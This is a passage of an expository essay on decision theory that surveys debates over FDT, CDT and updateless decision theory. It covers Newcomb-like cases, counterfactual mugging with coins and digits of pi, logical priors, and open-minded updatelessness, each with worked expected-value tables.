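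A commenter under MacAskill's essay had made a similar point on behalf of selfish people. UDT ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which person in it is *you*. Someone who cares especially about the person they are now can reason that if they are the simulation, their choice won't affect them, and if they are real, Left will kill them, so they should take Right. A second commenter replied that this person would have wanted to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. The first agreed, but saw no way to answer someone who says they didn't bind themselves, except by showing that such selfishness is a mistake.

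### Cases that don't need an unlucky error

An agent can see the bomb and still take Left only if the predictor has made an almost impossible error, which defenders of FDT emphasize. Critics have other cases that require little or no bad luck.

Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public. You can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that you will never face anything similar again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already facing blackmail and avoiding it isn't one of your options. The low price also makes FDT's advice depend on an extraordinary predictor. If ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, refusing is the better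 policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

In Procreation, another of Schwarz's cases, you must decide whether to have a child, knowing that it would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells you to have the child. A commenter tried to show that the case is contradictory if every generation reasons identically and infallibly. Schwarz replied that he meant a version in which your father only probably chose as FDT recommends, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better there.

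Bentham's Bulldog offers a case with the same structure. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. She wakes you if she predicts that you would, and otherwise leaves you asleep. If *W* is the value to you of waking and *L* is the harm to you of losing the leg, someone who would cut it off gets 0.999 × (*W* − *L*) on average, and someone who wouldn't gets 0.001 × *W*. The first policy is better whenever *W* exceeds *L* by more than about 0.1%. But thirty years later you have already woken, and cutting off your leg can't make that any likelier.

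Vaniver's comparison with the plane crash fails here. Nearly everyone who wakes is someone who would cut off a leg, so people who follow FDT are in the position their policy normally leads to, rather than being victims of a rare error. In that position, they do something that brings them only pain.

But Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. Your life is saved because someone predicts that you will later make a sacrifice, and once you are safe, making it gains you nothing more. Many people think you should pay the driver $1,000, but few will think you should cut off your leg. The leg is a greater sacrifice for a greater benefit. Thirty years have also passed, and nobody receives the leg. If these last two differences change your verdict, your reason for paying the driver was probably gratitude or your promise, neither of which involves choosing by policy. Followers of FDT can consistently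 accept both sacrifices, and followers of CDT and EDT can consistently reject both.

### Acts, dispositions and procedures

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT partly on the grounds that its followers end up with more utility. MacAskill replies that this claim conflates the questions of which act is best, which disposition is best to have, and which procedure is best to use when deciding. The standard for success can differ from the best procedure for meeting it. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

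He suggests judging all these things by one theory, such as CDT. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the right act is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility, and the right disposition is the one it would be best to have by the same measure. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is better to be someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what you are like. In Nesov's problem, global CDT implies that you should acquire the disposition to pay if you can do so before Omega makes its prediction. Paying after tails is then irrational, even though it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

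This accounts for nearly all the advantages that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT without recommending that anyone take the bomb. MacAskill concludes that FDT isn't really a rival of CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. He also doubts that any of the three is the best procedure to use, because no brain could carry out the calculations and because the best procedure depends on the world you live in. FDT would serve you badly, for example, in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

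Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction between beneficial and rational dispositions. Irrational people will be better off if someone arranges to reward them, so inferring their rationality from their success assumes that there is no such distinction. Each theory also does best by its own measure. In Bomb, those who take Right do better among people who face the bomb, while those who would take Left do better among people whose choice the predictor forecasts. Schwarz would rather ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits that he can't prove this test is better, just as neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdicts on the $1 blackmail from neutral premises.

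Demski thinks that distinguishing the levels makes the argument for FDT clearer but doesn't answer it. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should assign the best acts. He adds that global CDT can also evaluate your procedure's output for the inputs in Bomb. Fixing that output affects both your act and the simulation, so the best output is Left. MacAskill's approach then recommends Right as an act and Left as an output, but you can take only one box.

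MacAskill would have to answer that you perform acts and don't choose the outputs of your procedure "wherever it runs". That is a substantive claim about what you control, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. His distinction therefore explains how someone can admire the people who pay Omega and still think that paying is irrational, but it doesn't show that someone who also thinks paying is rational is wrong.

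### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Seven years after MacAskill's essay, Schmied proposed a compromise. He suggests that FDT's defenders may have been studying what it would be good to have committed yourself to, which he calls commitment theory, rather than decision theory. Everyone agrees that it helps to commit in advance to refusing blackmail or paying the driver. Schmied therefore recommends what he calls the great commitment, which is to resolve now always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to do. Someone who makes this commitment will act almost exactly as FDT recommends, even in Bomb, but will do so out of loyalty to their past self, without having to believe that burning to death is the rational choice.

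The proposal makes it easier to imagine someone taking Left. People do carry out resolutions after they have stopped wanting to, and some take pride in it. But their loyalty to a past self usually has limits. One of Schmied's readers said he would pay a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted him to, but he would not burn to death for that reason. He accepted that this would make him worse off on average. An accurate predictor would put a bomb in his box, and he would pay to avoid it.

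Yudkowsky objected that a follower of CDT who makes the great commitment ends up following Son of CDT rather than FDT. Such an agent disregards predictions made before the change and loses every race to commit first. Schmied had already argued that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough. That may be true of people, but Nesov's Omega could have made such close predictions before the commitment.

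Easwaran, the philosopher who had described von Korff's beggars and gods, was more sympathetic. In a comment to Schmied, he wrote that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. He thought Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, a conflict he said was familiar to act and rule utilitarians. His view is close to MacAskill's.

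But the defenders of FDT don't accept this reframing, and ultimately neither does Schmied. He told Easwaran that they claim the act itself is correct, and that he thinks they are right but explain it badly. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to his series of essays, he says that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments. The reframing is meant to start the conversation. Wei Dai objected even to that use, because he didn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational before anyone had ruled out a better account of rationality, on which you should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested speaking instead of two facets of rationality, one for choosing and one for committing.

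The proposal lets people who can still commit themselves agree about what to resolve today without agreeing about whether keeping the resolution will be rational or merely loyal. It does less to settle whether the act itself is rational, mostly giving it a new name. Someone who calls paying Omega "irrational but loyal" and someone who calls it "rational" may behave identically, yet they still disagree about whether you have reason to pay if you never made the commitment.

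## From which state of knowledge should the policy be chosen?

Even if you accept that you should follow the best policy regardless of what you have just learned, you still need a prior to rank the policies. In Nesov's problem the prior is easy to find, because the only thing you were unsure about is how a fair coin would land. Anyone who really met Omega would have been unsure about much more.

There might be a No-mega, for instance, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Say that before you meet either of them, you think No-mega will turn up with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. The policies to compare are still paying and refusing if Omega asks:

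- Paying: (1 − *p*) × $4,950 + *p* × $0
- Refusing: (1 − *p*) × $0 + *p* × $10,000

Paying is better when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, which gives the limit of about 33%. A commenter got 9/29, about 31%, by entering the prize as 10 and the stake as 1. That would be right if Omega asked for $1,000 instead of $100.

### Does meeting Omega change the odds?

An updateless agent leaves *p* unchanged when it meets Omega, whereas an updateful agent would set it to zero. No-mega pays according to what the agent would do if Omega asked for money, so the agent's answer to Omega also determines what No-mega would have given it. The updateless agent leaves the probability of heads at one half for the same reason.

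*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a LessWrong post, makes this into a dilemma. If the agent updates on having met Omega, why doesn't it update on the coin as well? If it updates on neither, it has to go by whatever it believed before it had heard of Omega, and nobody has said what that was. The answer depends on what the agent takes as known:

| Taken as known when ranking policies | Paying | Refusing | Better policy |
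|---|---|---|---|
| You have met Omega, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| You have met Omega | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| You will meet one of the two, with equal chances | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| You will meet one of the two, and No-mega is a quarter as likely as Omega | $3,960 | $2,000 | Pay |

One reply to the post defends the second row as a convention, on the grounds that thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory. On this view, you should change the thought experiment if the answer starts to depend on how common anti-muggers are. That seems fair for comparing theories, but it doesn't help someone who has accepted UDT and wants to know what it recommends.

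Another reply is that a real agent would have a broad prior, such as the universal prior, which favors hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. Describing No-mega requires describing Omega's game as well, so No-mega needs the longer program. Each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight. At Nesov's stakes, you should pay if No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. One extra bit makes it 0.5 times as likely, so No-mega's program must be at least two bits longer to justify paying. The post's author accepted that people probably had this kind of prior in mind, but doubted that anyone knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior.

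You could also imagine a third being who gives $10,000 to people who *would* pay Omega. If it is exactly as likely as No-mega, the two cancel and only Omega matters. But endless possible beings might reward or punish you for what you would do in situations that never arise, some with enormous stakes, and it would be lucky if they all canceled.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more general doubt of this kind. He thinks that CDT is wrong, and suspects that an attractive alternative would have you follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what you now know. This can mean taking a payoff you know to be lower, which he doesn't consider a decisive objection. But he finds it extremely unclear which position to judge from, and what policy you would choose from it. He has good reason to worry, since the verdict in the table changes from each row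 to the next.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In logical counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the ten-thousandth digit of pi is odd or even. Even corresponds to tails, so Omega announces that the digit is even and asks for the $100. Before you calculate the digit, you are logically uncertain about it, meaning that you could find the answer by computation alone. If you consider odd and even equally likely, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, as it does with the coin.

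When the mugging depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin toss, thinking longer before choosing a policy can hurt an updateless agent. The agent can set aside an observation of how a coin landed, but it can learn the digit through arithmetic, which it also needs for comparing policies. If it calculates that the digit is even before it settles on a policy, it leaves the odd case out of the sum and refuses to pay. Judged by what it knew before the calculation, refusing loses it $4,950 in expectation.

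*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* starts from a version with higher stakes that Wei Dai devised. A distant digit of pi determines whether a machine that wants only paperclips or one that wants only staples controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own favorite object or let the loser make 10²⁰ of the loser's favorite. While neither machine knows the digit, each would like both to follow a policy of giving way, because this gives it a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of its favorite object instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. But once the paperclip machine has calculated that it won, giving way brings it no paperclips.

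### Should an agent trust its own arithmetic?

Dai's early view was that an updateless agent should disregard what Omega announces about the digit but use what it calculates for itself. Suppose you can't work out the digit now but will be able to when Omega comes. Dai argued that you should want your later self to refuse if it finds that the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega will simulate your later self, the simulation will calculate that the digit is odd and pay, and you will get the prize. If the digit is even, you will keep your $100.

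The reply was that Omega asks what you would do if the digit were even, not the question Dai had assumed. Under Dai's policy you would refuse, so you get nothing when the digit is odd. The policy is better than always paying if Omega lets the simulation discover the true digit, and no better than always refusing if Omega doesn't.

It is hard to say what Omega should do instead, because if the digit is odd, there is no possible situation in which you correctly calculate that it is even. Omega could lie to the simulation, but a simulation that checks the arithmetic will notice. Another LessWrong commenter avoids the difficulty by having Omega make its prediction when neither of you has the computing power to find the digit. Omega estimates how likely you are to pay, and it can consider what you will do if the digit turns out even without imagining that mathematics is different.

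In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, cousin_it argues that an agent may be unable to trust its own arithmetic even if it wants to. The example is a program that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a successor that can. Omega will make the successor its usual offer, and the first program will get the proceeds. If the first program makes its successor pay, it is in effect accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any program willing to bet on digits of pi will take that bet, so the successor must pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

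So an agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself seems to need a fixed logical prior, a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that it keeps even after ruling some of them out. cousin_it found this startling because such an agent would accept bargains for the benefit of worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5. *Open problem thin logical priors* asks for a computable prior of roughly this kind that gives sensible answers about what would follow from each choice and "only knows a fixed set of logical facts".

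### Short proofs and long ones

cousin_it later built a small model of the problem in the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*. The agent can search only through short proofs. The predictor can search through proofs of medium length, which is enough to simulate the agent completely. Finding the digit takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 when it can prove the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of what each act would bring on even and on odd, adds the two amounts, and picks the act with the higher total.

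A short proof shows that paying brings −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if the predictor rewarded a refuser, which would require a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can also find a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together the two proofs would show that the digit is odd, and by assumption no medium-length proof can show this. So a refuser gets nothing, and the agent pays.

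cousin_it then pointed out a serious flaw. We know that the digit is hard to find, but the agent doesn't. For all it can prove, some medium-length proof might show that the digit is odd. The statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would then hold for every agent, simply because the digit isn't even, and the predictor would reward refusers too. To exclude this, the agent would have to prove that medium-length proofs never contradict one another, which is beyond the reach of short proofs. It therefore pays without any idea of what would happen if it refused. An agent too weak to find the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to find.

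Demski asked why the agent should need a proof, since it could guess from experience or from cryptographers' assumptions that a certain digit is hard to calculate. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with more computing time, might soon assign this a high probability. cousin_it agreed that it might, and suggested that the agent spend a small fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. The best successor would calculate the digit before making an ordinary bet on it, but would pay when Omega made its offer.

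### How much mathematics should you forget?

It is hard to say how long that fixed time should be. If the agent stops too early, Demski says, its beliefs may be so poor that it chooses a terrible policy. It might not even understand the offer. If it stops too late, it knows the answer and refuses. He sees no natural line between knowing too much and knowing too little.

His example is a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and that Omega asks for $100 if it isn't prime and rewards payers if it is. At Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy if the chance that the number is prime is above 1/101. What you should do then depends on how much you have noticed:

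| What you use to judge the number | Chance that it is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | about 1/230 | Refuse |
| It also ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | about 1/92 | Pay |
| It is also divisible by 3 | 0 | Refuse |

All of these are reasonable things to know about a number. None of them looks like the obvious place to stop.

A commenter proposed looking at how Omega picked the fact. Suppose Omega says that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided you would otherwise give it $1. The second prime is 3, and you can hardly be unsure of that. The commenter at first thought you should adopt the uncertainty Omega had when it made the offer. Demski objected that you have no reason to use Omega's beliefs instead of your own. You wouldn't give up $10 to gain $1,000,000 in a world you had always thought almost impossible, just because Omega had thought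 it likely.

They came closer to agreeing that Omega's method of choosing statements matters. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods and offers you a reward on condition that they are true, you should never pay. If it is equally likely to pick true and false statements, Demski thinks an agent might pay even when the statement is a plain contradiction, because a policy of paying earns more on average. Considering Omega's method is a promising way to resolve the problem, since you can be unsure about the method in the ordinary way without forgetting any mathematics, but you then need a prior over the methods Omega might use.

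### A guaranteed gain needs no logical prior

Leong constructed a version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma that uses a digit of pi and has the same payoffs. Omega asks you for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, and rewards you if you would have paid had you been told the opposite.

The advantage of paying in the two logical games, for different weights on odd, is as follows:

| Weight you give to odd | Logical counterfactual mugging | Leong's game, always paying against never paying |
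|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +$4,950 | +$9,900 |
| 1/101 | $0 | +$9,900 |
| 0 | −$100 | +$9,900 |

People who disagree about how much arithmetic to forget, including those who would forget none, can still agree that always paying beats never paying in Leong's game. Demski argues more generally that it is unclear what the "real" prior is under logical uncertainty, so choices that are good however the chances shift have a much better claim to be objectively good.

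Leong's game still requires Omega to predict how you would respond to something false. He argues that this is possible because an agent is like a program, which gives some output for every input, including one that describes an impossible situation. So Omega can predict what you would do if you were *told* that the digit is odd, even if it couldn't be odd.

That works as long as you can't check the digit. If you can, you could pay only when the announcement is false. Omega always tells you the truth, so you would keep your $100. It would predict that you would have paid on hearing the opposite, so you would also get the $10,000. This policy beats always paying by $100, whatever the digit is. Leong rules it out by choosing a digit that you can't calculate. His game therefore gives you a reason not to refuse every time, but whether always paying is the best policy depends on how much you can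 compute.

### Possibilities you hadn't thought of

So far the prior has included every relevant possibility, even if the weights were in doubt. But most people who first encounter Nesov's problem had never thought of No-mega, so they had not assigned it a probability. Should they keep the policy that looked best before they heard of No-mega?

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call an agent closed-minded if it does so. An open-minded agent instead asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. When it hears about No-mega, it chooses the value of *p* it should have started with, and refuses Omega if that value is above 0.33. Unlike an agent that updates in the ordinary way, it keeps the probability of heads at one half after hearing that the coin landed tails,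 because this gives it no new possibility to consider.

The proposal has a practical motive. If others can predict an agent's behavior, the agent gains by committing before they do, so agents may rush into commitments before they have thought properly. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems will do this and then be stuck with the results.

They illustrate the choice with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. A predictor moves first, after forecasting what Alice will do. If Alice would swerve on seeing it dare, it dares. If she would dare anyway, it swerves. Her best policy is therefore always to dare. But there is also a crazy kind of predictor, which dares whatever Alice would do. Her utilities for the two policies that matter are these:

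| What Alice does on seeing the predictor dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if the chance of a crazy predictor is above 1/10. Suppose that Alice has never imagined such a predictor. She plans to always dare, sees the predictor dare, and only then realizes that it may be crazy. A closed-minded Alice drives on, while an open-minded Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a chance of, say, one half, and swerves.

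A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that daring will put the idea into her head and make her swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues prove that no approach can always follow the policy that is best by the revised prior and always avoid such exploitation. They also consider an agent that is open-minded except where this would let others exploit it. In this game, that agent dares and expects −5 by its own revised prior. Macé and colleagues would rather accept the exploitation, and the payoffs in this game justify that preference, because once Alice takes crazy predictors seriously, she has much more to fear from a crash.

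A commenter on the forum version of Macé and colleagues' essay thought agents didn't need to plan for such changes, because you can't expect future evidence to shift your beliefs in any particular direction. Macé and colleagues saw no reason an open-minded agent would violate that rule. But Alice still has to decide whose prior to use once she has thought of the crazy predictor.

They don't say how she should choose the new prior. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, becoming aware of something new shouldn't change the ratios between the probabilities of things you had already considered. If you thought heads and tails equally likely before hearing of No-mega, you should still think so afterwards. But the rule doesn't determine how likely No-mega is, which is what you need to know. Critics also argue that a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Schipper (2025) extends the rule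 to agents who aren't fully confident in their prior. Such an agent holds several priors with different degrees of confidence and uses the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it adjusts the priors and its confidence in them, and may discard the prior it had been using. This is closer to how people react to a very surprising idea, but it also makes it harder for an updateless agent to predict which policy it will follow.

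### Demski's case for learning

Demski defends a broader form of open-mindedness, in which an agent can revise its prior because it has thought of something new or because it has learned which prior it ought to have.

He starts from the worry that an updateless agent with a broad prior may never learn. Before you know anything about the world, you might think you are equally likely to be born on Earth or in a world ruled by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If their reward is worth more to you than $4,950, you should refuse to pay Omega on Earth so that you would get the reward in the lizards' world. An updateful agent would stop considering the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth, but an updateless one may go on acting to earn their reward forever.

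Some readers thought this criticism was unfair to UDT. They argued that an ordinary Bayesian can also start with too much faith in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, and that for every world of lizards who reward one policy, there may be another whose inhabitants punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his claim, but he still expected that imaginary worlds would often influence an agent with a broad prior more than what it knew about its own world.

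A similar problem arises if Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 on the same toss. Demski suspects that most people would eventually feel foolish for paying, especially if a digit of pi were used instead of a coin. He considers a condition called eventual learning, under which the agent chooses policies using its beliefs from some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. An agent that always used its beliefs from a year earlier would pay for about 52 weeks and then stop. It would lose $5,200 on tails in return for $520,000 on heads.

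He also sketches a bargain between the branches. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times, always using the same toss. Instead of adding up the results on heads and tails, you multiply your final wealth on one by your final wealth on the other, as in a standard solution to bargaining problems. If you pay *n* times, the product is

(500 − 100*n*) × (500 + 10,000*n*).

This is highest when you pay twice, which leaves you with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. Maximizing expected value would have you pay all five times, leaving you with nothing on tails. Demski doesn't claim that the first rule is right, and it wouldn't explain why you should agree to pay at all on tails, where you get nothing in return.

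Demski's main argument is that we don't know exactly which prior we endorse. Suppose you are building a powerful AI to act on your behalf, and you have narrowed your own prior down to two candidates. You can't tell which is really yours, but the AI will be able to. If acting on the wrong one would be a catastrophe, you want the AI to find out which is yours and use it, rather than give both equal weight forever. He thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out what we ought to believe.

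### Objections to open-mindedness

cousin_it replied that ordinary UDT can already handle this. Imagine two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other bringing a loss of $10,000, where a long calculation will tell you which is which. The best policy by the prior is to do the calculation and open the right envelope. If there is no time, the best policy is to open neither. So an updateless agent learns whenever learning is worthwhile.

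Demski answered with a case in which the possibilities interfere with one another. An agent may be in a world where only rainbows have value or one where only puppies do, with equal probability, and it will find out which. Filling the first world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling the second with puppies is worth 90. Now suppose instead that each set of values also applies to what happens in the other world. If rainbows are what matters, they matter in the puppy world too, and the reverse. The averages become:

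| Policy | Each set of values covers its own world | Each set covers both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what has value in the world you are in | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

An updateless agent whose values cover both worlds makes rainbows even after discovering that it is in the puppy world. Demski concludes that such an agent learns what to value only if its prior gives little weight to hypotheses in which its values cover other worlds. cousin_it wasn't sure that those hypotheses make sense. Demski said that his argument doesn't need them to, since a broad prior will include many hypotheses that don't.

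Another objection is that an agent that isn't fully updateless has a reason to modify itself to become so. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that one with a foolish prior probably wouldn't. This reply is fair, but it only removes an argument for full updatelessness and doesn't support open-minded updatelessness.

Some readers doubted that any formal compromise could work. If you update on something, another agent may be able to exploit that. If you don't, you may be stuck with a mistake, and you can't tell in advance which information is safe to learn from. Martín Soto takes a similar view in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He agrees that updatelessness is what you need if you only want to maximize expected value by your prior. But he thinks updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex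 environments, because they get trapped by their priors and fail to coordinate with one another. Demski replied to the doubters that an agent can get part of the benefit of each approach by accepting some of Omega's offers and declining others. That is true over a series of offers, but Nesov's problem has only one.

### Dai's own doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai, who invented UDT, writes that he is no longer sure whether it is even on the right track. He thinks its defenders might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles instead of as an advance.

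Two of the problems he lists are about logical uncertainty. He doesn't know how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work, or how to define the logical consequences of a choice. The race to commit also makes it harder to choose a standpoint. Agents can race in what he calls logical time, which depends on who has worked out what about whom. An agent may therefore gain by settling its policy before it has thought much, when its prior is at its worst.

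Other problems concern what UDT assumes about the agent. UDT does not allow for the special concern that people seem to have for themselves. It also treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where such preferences would come from. Finally, UDT assumes that you can inspect your own source code to see which other decisions are correlated with yours. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about whether Omega's prediction matches what they do.

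Dai also points out that followers of CDT can do better than followers of UDT. This can happen when a few CDT followers are mixed in with many UDT followers, and people are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing who follows which theory. If 1% follow CDT and defect while everyone else cooperates, and the payoffs are the same as in the dilemma against an exact copy, the cooperators average $1.98 and the defectors $2.98. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems on his list.
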